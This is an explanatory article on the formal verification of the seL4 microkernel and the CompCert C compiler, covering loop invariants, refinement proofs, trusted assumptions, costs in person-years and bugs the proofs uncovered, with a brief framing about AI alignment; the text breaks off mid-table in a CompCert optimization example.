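# The verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert: what proving code correct cost, what it prevented, and what it suggests for AI alignment

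## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. seL4 and CompCert are two of the best-known programs with such proofs. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Its developers published their proof in 2009. CompCert is a compiler, which translates programs written in C into the instructions that a processor executes. Xavier Leroy first published on it in 2006. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Both programs bear on the alignment question of whether a small component with a proof can limit the harm that a large system without one might do.

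A kernel divides memory and processor time among programs and keeps each program away from the others' data. It runs in a privileged mode of the processor, where nothing protects the machine from faults in the code. In Windows and Linux, the privileged code includes device drivers and much else, so an attacker who finds a bug in a graphics driver may take control of the whole system. A microkernel, such as seL4, is a kernel with as little code as possible, typically around 10,000 lines. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

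Compiler bugs are harder to see. In a miscompilation, the compiler silently produces machine code that does something other than what the source program specifies. The programmer can't find the error by reading the source, because it is in the machine code. So even a flawless program can fail if the kernel it runs on or the compiler that translated it has a bug.

### Why testing is not enough

Programmers usually gain confidence in code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. *seL4* illustrates the limits of this method with a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, both pass and together cover every line and branch. The fragment still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0.

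A program usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. Two 32-bit integers have 2^64 possible combinations, and testing every one at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. In a proof, we reason about an arbitrary x and y, so the result holds for every pair, just as a school geometry proof about an arbitrary triangle holds for every triangle.

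### A proof that fails, and its repair

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array (a numbered row of values) by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. This version in C returns the first position whose element is at least x, or n if no such element exists:

```c
int search(int a[], int n, int x) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n;
    while (lo < hi) {
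        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < x) lo = mid + 1;
        else            hi = mid;
    }
    return lo;
}
```

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here the caller must supply an array of n elements in ascending order. The function must then return a position r, between 0 and n, such that every element before r is smaller than x and every element from r onwards is at least x.

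The loop is the awkward part, since it may run any number of times. The standard solution, which Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, trace to Floyd and Hoare, is to find an invariant: a condition that holds before and after every step of the program, in this case every pass through the loop. For the search it has these clauses:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n
- every element before lo is smaller than x
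- every element from hi onwards is at least x

At the start, lo is 0 and hi is n, so no elements lie before lo or from hi onwards, and the invariant holds trivially. When the loop stops, lo is no longer below hi, and the invariant's first clause rules out lo being above hi, so the two are equal. If we call their shared value r, the invariant becomes the specification.

That leaves a single pass of the loop to check. Suppose the invariant holds, lo < hi, and the midpoint satisfies lo ≤ mid < hi. Then mid is a valid position in the array. If a[mid] is smaller than x, so is everything before it, because the array ascends, and setting lo to mid + 1 preserves the invariant. Otherwise everything from mid onwards is at least x, and setting hi to mid preserves it. The gap hi − lo shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end.

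The proof now depends on lo ≤ mid < hi. This holds for mathematical integers, because when lo < hi, half of lo + hi, rounded down, is at least lo and less than hi. But on most machines a C int has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If an array has 2,000,000,000 elements and x is near the end, the first pass sets mid to 1,000,000,000 and lo to 1,000,000,001. The second pass adds lo to hi, which is still 2,000,000,000, and the sum of 3,000,000,001 doesn't fit. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,294,967,295, and half of that is not a valid position in any array. In C the overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the C standard allows anything to happen afterwards.

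A proof that treats ints as the machine does therefore has one more thing to establish, namely that lo + hi is at most 2,147,483,647. The invariant bounds lo and hi separately by n and gives no such bound on their sum. The proof stops there. Marché and Filliâtre, in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, report this outcome for their own C version, where the verification tool could not prove the condition about overflow. The corrected line is:

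```c
int mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
```

Since lo < hi, the difference hi − lo is at least 1 and at most n. Half of it, rounded down, is smaller than the difference, so adding that half to lo gives a result below hi. Nothing overflows, lo ≤ mid < hi holds, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Overflow Checking*, a page in the manual for the Go verifier Gobra, tests a nearly identical program. Gobra flags the original midpoint line and reports no errors after the same correction.

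Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and tested it too. Two decades later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, pointed out that it contained the faulty midpoint calculation. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug, which was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Triggering the bug takes an array of roughly a billion elements, which was inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book. Bloch's first repair for C was also faulty, because it still relied on signed overflow, and a reader's correction followed in 2008.

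Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that it must also be tested. That is sound advice, but the episode is weaker evidence against proof than it looks. Bentley's argument was right for mathematical integers, and Bertrand Meyer, writing for Communications of the ACM, quotes a remark in Bentley's original article that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", with word overflow among the open points. Checking the proof by computer would have helped only if the checker modeled the machine's integers correctly. Gobra doesn't check for overflow unless the user turns that check on. With the check on, it reports an error for an array length too large for 32 bits if the user selects 32-bit integers, but not if the user selects 64-bit integers.

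### No crash, the right answer, no leak

People use the word "verified" for claims of very different strength. A weak claim is that the search never reads outside its array and never overflows. Proving this is useful because attackers exploit memory errors, but a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy the claim.

Functional correctness is the much stronger property that a program behaves exactly as its specification allows, but a proof of it is only as good as the specification. If we change the midpoint line to `mid = lo`, the condition lo ≤ mid < hi still holds, so the same proof still works. But the program now steps through the array one element at a time, as Meyer notes in a later Communications of the ACM article. It may need two billion passes where binary search needs about 31, and it still meets the specification, which doesn't limit running time.

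Proofs of functional correctness for something as large as a kernel usually take the form of refinement, which means proving that an abstract description of a program permits everything a more detailed version can do. Gerwin Klein's *Operating System Verification* gives a simple example. The abstract description is "pick an element of a set", a more detailed one is "pick the smallest", and the code keeps the set as a sorted list and takes the first entry. To prove refinement, one first defines a relation between the states of the code and the states of the abstract description. One then shows that whenever the code takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract description permits a step that leaves the two related again. These proofs also rely heavily on invariants, which in a kernel must hold before and after each call but may fail briefly during it.

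Refinement is useful because many properties, once proved about the short abstract description, also hold for the code. Confidentiality is a harder case. Suppose x, the value searched for, is secret. The positions that the loop reads depend on x, and another program on the same processor might infer them from delays in the memory cache, which would leak x even though the search returns the right answer. One precise version of confidentiality is non-interference, which requires that whatever an attacker's program observes stay the same if we delete all the actions of the program that holds the secret.

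Klein warns that ordinary refinement does not always preserve this property. For example, an abstract description might permit either 0 or 1 as an answer, regardless of any secret. Code that always answers with the value of a secret bit satisfies that description but reveals the bit. A proof of functional correctness therefore does not establish that a system keeps secrets, and seL4's developers were careful not to claim that theirs did.

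### What the computer checks

The argument about binary search fits on a page, and a careful reader can check it. Proofs about whole kernels are long, detailed and repetitive, which Klein considers one of the worst combinations for human error. People therefore write them in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks them mechanically. A person supplies the invariants and the main steps, and the software fills in routine steps where it can and rejects any step that does not follow.

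Isabelle's design limits the damage that bugs in the proof assistant can do. Only a small core of functions can create a theorem, and those functions correspond to the axioms and inference rules of the logic. All the other code, including the code that searches for proofs, has to go through the core. A bug in the search code can prevent a user from proving something true, but it cannot make a false statement a theorem. Users therefore need to trust only the core, which is small enough for people to inspect. As another safeguard, users can export the finished proof to a separate checker, which the seL4 developers estimate would take a few hundred lines of code.

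Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. It doesn't matter who found the proof or how, and a reviewer who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof and can concentrate on the claim it is meant to prove.

### What the proof leaves on trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Security engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the parts of a system that could bypass its protections. Even the corrected search has a long trusted computing base. The compiler must translate the C faithfully, and the processor must add and compare as its manual describes. The kernel must keep other programs from altering the array during the search. The checker's core must be sound, and its model of C must match the real language, down to the width of an int. The caller must also supply a sorted array and the correct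 value of n, because the guarantee covers only those inputs.

Klein puts most of the remaining risk in the specification itself, because a formula can mean something other than what its author thinks. "Every user has some password" and "some password works for every user" differ in logic only by the order of two symbols. A contradictory condition on the inputs is worse, because no input satisfies it and every program therefore meets the specification. No proof assistant can detect that a consistent specification describes the wrong program. Klein recommends that people read the specification and, where possible, run and test it.

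Nobody can prove anything about a physical machine, only about a mathematical model of one, as Bentley's proof illustrates. Fetzer argued in 1988 that this makes program verification impossible. Klein replies that the same reasoning would rule out every science that uses mathematics to predict the world. A proof can still shorten the list of things that might be wrong. The compiler and the kernel are on that list for almost every program, so they are good places to start.

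Researchers began trying to verify operating systems in the 1970s. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, completed about 90% of the specifications for a secure Unix kernel but only about 20% of the proofs about its code, and it assumed that the compiler was correct. The Provably Secure Operating System, begun in 1973, produced a detailed design and a few illustrative proofs, and its designers, Neumann and Feiertag, wrote in *PSOS Revisited* (2003) that it would be incorrect to call the system proven secure. *Analysis of a kernel verification* describes Honeywell's SCOMP as the first commercially available formally verified operating system. SCOMP was meant to meet a government standard that required formal specification and verification of the design. In *Kit*, Bevier (1988) proved a kernel correct down to its machine code, but that kernel had only some 300 instructions and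 no file system, shared memory or way to start a new process. As far as Klein could establish in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, nobody before seL4 had completed a correctness proof for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The seL4 proof still assumed that the C compiler was correct, and CompCert was an attempt to prove the compiler correct as well.

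## What was proved about the seL4 kernel, and what did it cost?

On 29 July 2009, a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed its proof about seL4 by removing the last "sorry", a word that the proof assistant Isabelle accepts in place of a proof not yet written. The kernel's developers still celebrate the date every year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The group proved several more properties of the kernel over the next five years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes all of this work and what it cost.

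seL4 offers programs very little: threads (running sequences of instructions), separate address spaces, messages between programs, and control over memory. Programs make requests through six system calls. One of them merely gives up the processor. The other five require a capability, which is a token that identifies an object, such as a page of memory, and gives its holder certain rights over it. Most of what the group proved about security concerns who can hold which capabilities.

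### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel. The most general is the abstract specification, which sets out what every system call does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it. For example, it defines the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, as picking any runnable thread or a special idle thread, with no mention of priorities.

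The executable specification fills in the details. Its scheduler keeps a queue for each priority, searches the queues from the highest priority down, and switches to the first runnable thread it finds. The team's operating-system programmers wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle to produce this specification. The programmers could test the design by running real user programs on the prototype with a hardware simulator while their colleagues worked on the proofs.

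The prototype could not serve as the finished kernel because Haskell needs a runtime system much bigger than seL4 itself, and that runtime's garbage collection is unsuitable for real-time work. The programmers therefore rewrote the kernel in C by hand, which took three weeks for the initial version. The proof is about the resulting Isabelle text and C code, so nobody has to trust either of the translations that produced them.

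The main theorem is that the C code refines the abstract specification, which means that the specification permits whatever the kernel does in response to a system call, a fault or an interrupt. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, and the theorem follows because refinement is transitive. The model represents user programs as steps that may change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem holds whether those programs are well behaved, buggy or malicious.

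To prove anything about C code, the team needed a mathematical model of C. Kernels do arithmetic on addresses and reinterpret the same bytes as different types, so the model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes and builds C's types on top of that. The model covers only part of C, so the programmers could not take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use `goto`.

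Most of the labor went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. In the proof that connects the two specifications, invariants took about 80% of the effort. The code that reuses memory shows why the kernel needs them. Before the kernel puts a block of memory to a new use, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents, and searching all of memory would take far too long. seL4 instead keeps a tree that records which capability came from which. Slightly simplified, the relevant invariants are these:

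- If an object refers to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
- Any capability for an object inside a free block lies below that block's own capability in the tree.
- References can be followed both ways: if x refers to y, the kernel can find x from y.

If the block's capability has nothing below it, then no capability exists for any object in the block, so no object there refers to anything. Because references run both ways, nothing elsewhere refers to those objects either. The proof guarantees that the kernel can safely reuse the block after only a simple comparison of pointers.

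The 2009 theorem covered seL4's C code but assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. The team first tried to remove that assumption with CompCert, which compiled seL4 after minor changes. The resulting kernel crashed because the scripts for the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, depended on details of how the usual compiler, GCC, works. That was easy to fix. A harder problem was that seL4 converts integers to pointers, for instance in the code for page tables, which the C standard effectively forbids. The team understood CompCert's theorem to cover only programs that obey the standard on this point, and therefore not to apply to seL4.

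The team returned to GCC and checked its output instead. One tool turns each function's machine code into a logical description of its behavior, using a model of the Arm processor that researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then try to show that the machine code does only what the C code allows. At GCC's modest optimization setting, -O1, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except some hardware routines that the team already assumed to be correct. At -O2, which developers normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. It found no genuine compiler bugs. This check gives slightly weaker assurance than the rest of the proof because it relies on the solvers and a translation tool as well as on small proof-checking cores like Isabelle's.

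### Integrity and confidentiality

Code can follow its specification and still let one program overwrite another's memory, if the specification allows it. The group therefore went on to prove that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning that no program changes data without authorization, and confidentiality, meaning that no program learns data without authorization.

What a program is authorized to do is hard to define. Suppose thread A holds no capability for thread B, but B is waiting for a message that A may send. When A sends it, the kernel correctly changes B's status from blocked to running, so A has altered B's state. To handle such cases, the team describes a system by a policy, a graph in which each node stands for a group of objects, such as a program and its memory, and each arrow for a permission, such as reading, writing or sending.

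Two theorems then cover each step that the kernel takes on behalf of an untrusted program. Authority confinement means that if the capabilities in the system are within the policy before the step, they are still within it afterwards. Integrity means that the step changes the system's state only in ways that the policy allows this program to change it. Because authority confinement keeps the capabilities within the policy for the next step, both properties hold over runs of any length. The policy has to be sensible, so it may not, for example, let an untrusted program pass capabilities to another group.

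Confidentiality needs a different kind of argument, because a program can learn something without leaving any trace in memory of where the information came from. The team proved a form of non-interference, which compares two possible runs of the kernel. The runs start from machine states that are identical in everything program P can observe. If the program now running may send information to P, the states must also be identical in everything the running program can observe. They may differ in any other way. The proof shows that after the kernel runs for one step from each state, what P can observe is still identical, so P has learned nothing that the policy forbids.

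As the earlier example of a secret bit showed, ordinary refinement can break this property when a specification leaves choices open. The team therefore had to write a second version of the abstract specification that settled every choice programs could observe, and then repair the existing proofs. That took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs. Because the scheduler's decisions could carry information from one program to another, the team also replaced it with one that gives groups of programs fixed turns. The theorem also requires device interrupts to be off, so drivers have to repeatedly check their devices for events.

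These theorems apply to a system whose starting state fits its policy. Developers can describe such a state in a language called capDL, listing every object and who holds which capabilities. A small program then sets up the system to match. By 2014 the group had proved the design of that program correct, but not yet its C code.

### What the proofs take for granted

The assumptions have changed less than the proofs. In 2014 they covered the assembly code, the boot code, cache management, and the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists all four, with about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm and about 1,200 lines of boot code. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, also names the unverified initialization code and the abstract treatment of caches and memory hardware as current limitations. The compiler and linker are the only large item removed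 from the assumptions, and only for processors that have the machine-code check.

Some of these assumptions are less safe than they sound. In the formal model, a masked interrupt, one the kernel has told the hardware to hold back, never arrives. Klein and colleagues often saw such interrupts arrive on one of their development boards. A code reviewer who trusted the model would have deleted the code that handles them.

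Memory raises two further problems. The first is that some devices write to memory directly, bypassing the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that these devices are absent or behave properly, so their drivers must also be verified for the guarantee to hold. Some hardware can confine such devices, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations takes it into account. The second problem is that the kernel reaches its own data through the same address-translation hardware it uses to confine programs. The team proved a set of conditions under which this works as expected, but people drew up that set, and Isabelle did not ensure that it was complete.

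The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The foundation says this is false. The model does not represent time, so the theorem does not cover leaks through timing.

Anyone can read the assumptions behind the seL4 proof, which is an unusual advantage. A thread on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, lists the proof files that state the machine and boot assumptions in formal logic. A reviewer can concentrate on those files, the specification and about 1,500 lines of unproved code.

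### A kernel designed to be provable

The team wrote seL4 from scratch so that a proof would be feasible, and that aim explains several of its design decisions. For example, most system calls work in two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, so the invariants hold almost automatically during this phase. It then carries out the operation, which can no longer fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation, and nobody has to prove that it undoes one correctly.

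Interrupts were a greater problem for the proof. If one could arrive at any moment, the team would have to show that every intermediate state of the kernel is safe for whatever code runs next, so seL4 runs with interrupts switched off. Most operations are short enough that this does no harm. During long ones, such as deleting a large object, the kernel checks at a few chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel records its progress in the object or in the last capability for it, exits completely, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The restarted call repeats all its checks, so the proof needs no special conditions about what the interrupt might have changed.

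The kernel also leaves decisions about memory to programs. At startup it hands all free memory to the first user program. A program that later needs a kernel object, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory for it. The proof then has to show only that the kernel carries out these requests safely, not that programs divide the memory wisely. This design also helped with the security proofs, because every piece of kernel data belongs to an identifiable program.

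Keeping the kernel small helped most. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, writes in *seL4* (2026) that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a program into independent modules can reduce this effort, but a minimal kernel has few such modules. Its parts depend on one another so closely that each invariant must hold across the whole kernel, including functions that seem unrelated to it.

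### The kinds of bug that the theorem excludes

If the assumptions hold, the proof rules out whole classes of error in the verified code. The developers' earlier article, also titled *seL4*, lists them, and the reasons differ from one class to the next:

- **Injected code.** The specification describes everything the kernel may do, and running an attacker's code as part of the kernel is not in it.
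- **Buffer overflows.** To prove that the C code never fails, the team had to show that every array access stays within bounds.
- **Null pointers.** Each use of a pointer in the C code generates a separate condition that the pointer is not null, and the team proved all of them.
- **Pointers to the wrong kind of data.** The kernel deliberately gets around C's type rules in places. Invariants guarantee that each reference it uses still leads to an object of the expected type.
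- **Memory leaks and use of freed memory.** Here the design deserves part of the credit. Programs supply the memory for kernel objects, and the invariants about capabilities show that no dangerous references survive when the kernel reuses it.
- **Endless loops.** The team proved that every system call finishes, by reasoning about the specification instead of the code.
- **Arithmetic errors.** The C model generates a condition for each operation that could overflow, divide by zero or shift a number too far.
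- **Unchecked arguments.** The specification defines a response to every request, including malformed ones, and the C code has to give that response.

The proofs do not protect programs from their own mistakes. A bad driver can still hang, for example, although a properly configured supervisor program stays in control. The theorem also does not rule out a mistake in the specification, though the integrity and confidentiality theorems show that the specification has at least some of the properties people want.

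### The bugs that the proof uncovered

Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on user input, or side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation.

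By the time the proof about the C code started, students had used the kernel in several projects, and developers were adapting it to x86 processors. Use and testing had revealed 16 bugs in the C code. The proof revealed another 144, which were typos, misreadings and places that somebody forgot to update. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the C code tested for that value, but in one place it tested for null instead. None of the 144 was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because the C programmers had worked from a specification that their colleagues had already verified. But many of the bugs were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

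The 16 bugs found by testing came from early use of a young kernel, and more testing would presumably have found more, so the counts don't show that proof finds nine times as many bugs as testing. A better argument for proof is that the team found a surprising number of simple typos in the executable specification, which it had already tested relatively well.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the foundation's own count, but anyone has been able to inspect the code and proofs since 2014.

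### Person-years and dollars

Klein and colleagues give the effort for each part of the work. They tracked it week by week for security, capDL and the fastpath, a hand-tuned shortcut through the kernel for the most common kinds of message. The other figures are rough, conservative estimates.

| Work | Breakdown | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | Haskell prototype 2.0, C code 0.2 | 2.2 |
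| Correctness proof | Tools and libraries 9.0, writing the specifications 0.5, abstract-to-executable proof 8.0, executable-to-C proof 3.0 | 20.5 |
| Fastpath proof | | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | Integrity 0.6, new scheduler 0.2, settling open choices in the specification 1.5, confidentiality 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Machine-code proof | | 2.0 |
| capDL | Specification 0.6, proof 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **31.2** |

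(The parts of the security work add up to 4.0, probably because of rounding.) So the group spent 29 person-years on proofs and proof tools, about 13 times the effort it spent building the kernel.

The security proofs took relatively little work because the kernel's correctness proof was already done. The team could prove integrity for the short abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years, compared with the 3.4 it took.

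People also quote figures of 11, 20 and 25 person-years for seL4, and each has a different scope. The 11 covers only the two refinement proofs, and Heiser, who uses this figure, says it leaves out reusable frameworks. The 20 covers the whole correctness proof with its tools, rounded down from 20.5. The 25 is an older figure, which Klein described as the effort for every part of the project, including exploratory work and models that the final proof did not use. He attributed about 12 person-years to the kernel proof itself. On its statistics page, the group instead explains the 25 as design, documentation, implementation and verification together, which comes to 22.7 in the later accounts. Toby (2015), a NICTA researcher writing on the seL4 mailing list, recommended treating the 2014 paper as authoritative.

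The 22.7 person-years spent on the kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. Klein had earlier given about $700 per line for the 25 person-years. The effort differs by only a tenth, so most of the difference in cost must come from the assumed price of labor. For 8,700 lines, the earlier figure implies about $240,000 per person-year and the later one about $140,000.

Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof, or 8 with the kernel itself, because the tools and methods already existed. That would be $127 per line. An industry rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Klein admits the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification.

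The 2014 paper concludes that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software, which seems optimistic. The paper compares the forecast of 8 person-years with an estimate of 4 for an unverified seL4, which came from a tool that predicts cost from the number of lines of code. The team actually built the kernel itself in 2.2 person-years. The forecast is nearly four times that figure, and the 22.7 person-years the team spent on the verified kernel are about ten times that figure.

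### The effect on speed

Programs on a microkernel exchange messages for almost everything, so developers judge such kernels by how many processor cycles they take to deliver an empty message. Verified seL4 needed 227 cycles in 2014. OKL4, a related kernel with a shortcut written by hand in assembly code, needed 206 on the same hardware, and the best unverified version of seL4 needed 188. The proof was responsible for some of the difference. It exposed rare cases that seL4's own shortcut, the fastpath, handled wrongly, and the extra checks raised the count from 224 to 259 before further tuning brought it down. Compiling at -O1, the setting for which the machine-code check fully worked, typically made system calls another 15 to 25% slower, and the fastpath 38% slower.

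These losses are modest compared with that of the UCLA kernel of the 1970s, whose developers reported that the simplifications needed for verification had made it ten times slower.

Verification had a larger effect on the longest time an interrupt might have to wait. The team calculated that the delay could not exceed 481 microseconds, and the longest it observed was 95. Without a proof to complete, the team thought it could lower the guaranteed limit to about 60, not far from the 41 it calculated for QNX, a commercial real-time system. That would require the kernel to check for interrupts at many more points during complex operations. Each such point adds new invariants, most of them hard to prove, so the team accepted the longer delay. A delay of half a millisecond is acceptable in many real-time systems but not all.

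### Keeping the proofs up to date

A proof applies to one exact version of the code. The seL4 developers therefore rerun their proofs automatically after each change, much as other programmers rerun their tests. Someone then has to repair any proofs that fail. The 200,000 lines of proof in 2009 had become 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications by 2014. Heiser puts the total in 2026 at well over a million, for a kernel that still has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

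The effort of re-verifying a change depends more on which invariants it disturbs than on how much code it touches. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled several existing ones also took a day to write, and its proof took one person less than a week or so. But when the developers added a kind of capability that the kernel creates during a message and deletes after a single use, repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but many invariants depended on the careful restrictions under which the kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities. Klein and colleagues note that, in return, developers no longer spend time fixing implementation bugs in the code once it is verified.

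Verifying seL4 on new hardware takes additional work. The proofs used to depend on details such as the memory addresses of devices, so even simple changes for a new board required a verification expert, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). The foundation's 2024 slides, *sel4 verification*, list 18 of 32 configurations as verified. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since been working to automate the proofs for new boards.

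What "verified" means depends on the type of processor. The proofs for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V (an open processor design) cover functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the machine code. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, describes the RISC-V machine-code proof as the first for seL4 on a 64-bit processor design. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026, having already proved functional correctness and integrity, but users still have to trust the compiler. For 64-bit x86, the foundation lists only functional correctness, without the fastpath.

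Until June 2026, confidentiality in seL4 required groups of programs to run on a permanent timetable that developers set when they built the kernel. That month, Proofcraft delivered and verified a way to load several timetables and switch between them, so a system can give programs long turns while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

Later that month, Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V. This version is for machines such as cars, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. For instance, it can limit a network driver to 2 microseconds out of every 10, so that a control program always has time to finish. The feature changed so much of the kernel that verifying it had been a priority for years. In March, Heiser had expected the work to finish in 2027. Proofcraft is now due to adapt the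 proof to 64-bit Arm.

The largest remaining gap is multicore machines, because all the completed proofs cover a kernel running on one core. A multicore version of seL4 exists and relies on a single lock (Heiser, *seL4 Research Update*, 2022), but it has no completed proof. The developers' current approach is to run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which keeps each copy close to the verified single-core kernel. Gerwin Klein, Proofcraft's chief scientist, presented work on the proof for this design in April 2026, and it was still in progress in July. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Program* (2026) lists, under explorations and proposals, a September talk on a single kernel shared by all cores.

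## What was proved about the CompCert compiler, and did the proof survive testing?

The developers of CompCert proved a compiler correct for every program it accepts, whereas the seL4 team checked GCC's translation of a single kernel. Xavier Leroy led the work on CompCert at Inria, a French research institute, and the first public version appeared in March 2008. According to CompCert's manual, the proof now covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations.

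### The theorem and its conditions

A correct compiler preserves what a program does, so the theorem needs a precise account of what programs do. The developers wrote mathematical definitions of C and of each processor's assembly language, which assign to every program its possible behaviors. A behavior is a record of the program's inputs and outputs in order, together with how the run ends. It may end normally, never end, or "go wrong", which is Leroy's term for attempting an undefined operation such as reading outside an array. Slightly simplified, the theorem is this:

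> If the compiler turns a source program S into assembly code C without reporting an error, then every behavior B of C either equals or improves on some behavior B′ of S.

The compiled program's behavior can improve on the source program's only if the source program goes wrong. Suppose the source program reads a number, prints a line and then reads outside an array. The compiled program must also read the number and print the line, but after that it may do anything.

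If the source program S never goes wrong, every behavior of the compiled code C is also a behavior of S. Any property proved for all of S's behaviors therefore holds for C too. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents this as the main reason to verify a compiler. Verification tools for critical software almost always examine the source code, so a compiler bug could make their results false for the compiled code.

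This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. Leroy's team had to define the languages, but its task was easier than the seL4 team's in one respect, because it did not have to write a separate description of what each compiled program should do.

The theorem covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to check whether CompCert accepts useful programs.

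The condition about going wrong means the compiler doesn't repair faulty programs. CompCert gives a definite result to some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, including signed overflow. The faulty binary search would therefore get a negative midpoint, as it does in Java, and read outside its array, after which the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the program's behavior.

C also leaves some choices to the compiler. If two functions each print a line and a program adds their results, the standard allows either line to come first. The compiled program has to follow one of the allowed orders, which may not be the one the programmer expected.

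The theorem's definition of behavior excludes running time and memory use, so a compiled program can be slow, or leak a secret through its timing, without violating the theorem.

The theorem covers compilation from a syntax tree, the data structure that represents a C program after parsing, to a similar structure for assembly code. It does not cover the preprocessor, some of the early simplifications, the assembler or the linker. According to CompCert's website, the guarantee applies only to whole programs compiled by CompCert, although CompCert's output can be linked with libraries from GCC.

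### A chain of small translations

CompCert compiles C to assembly in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages that look less and less like C. An early pass replaces C's different kinds of loops with infinite loops and explicit exits. A later one breaks expressions into single operations and arranges them in a graph that shows which can follow which. Other passes assign variables to the processor's registers, flatten the graph into a list, and decide where each function keeps its data on the stack.

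Each pass has its own proof that it preserves behavior. To combine two of these proofs, suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into C. If either pass reports an error, so does the whole compiler, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, C's behavior equals or improves on I's, and I's equals or improves on S's, so C's equals or improves on S's. Repeating this argument for each remaining pass proves the theorem for the whole compiler.

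Several of CompCert's intermediate languages differ only slightly from one another. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert with Leroy, said in an interview (Kamburjan 2024, *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*) that the number of languages surprises compiler writers. She said that having so many lets the developers divide the proof into parts and maintain it more easily. Even so, Leroy found many translations that the compiler literature treats as obvious surprisingly hard to prove.

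### One optimization, step by step

The proof for each pass uses a simulation, which compares the program before and after the pass as both run. Consider a simple optimization that removes a calculation whose result the program never uses:

```
1:  a = 100 / x
2:  b = x * 2
3:  a = b + 5
4:  return a
```

Line 3 overwrites a before anything reads the value from line 1, so the optimizer replaces line 1 with an instruction that does nothing. To prove that this is safe, we need a relation between the states of the original and optimized programs, as in seL4's refinement proofs. The relation can't require all variables to have the same values, because a differs between the two programs after line 1.

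The solution is to ignore variables that no longer matter. A variable is live at some point if the program may still read its current value, and dead otherwise. The relation is that both programs are at the same line, with the same memory contents and the same value for every live variable. With x = 4, the runs look like this:

| About to run | Live variables | Original program | Optimized program |
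|---|---|---|---|
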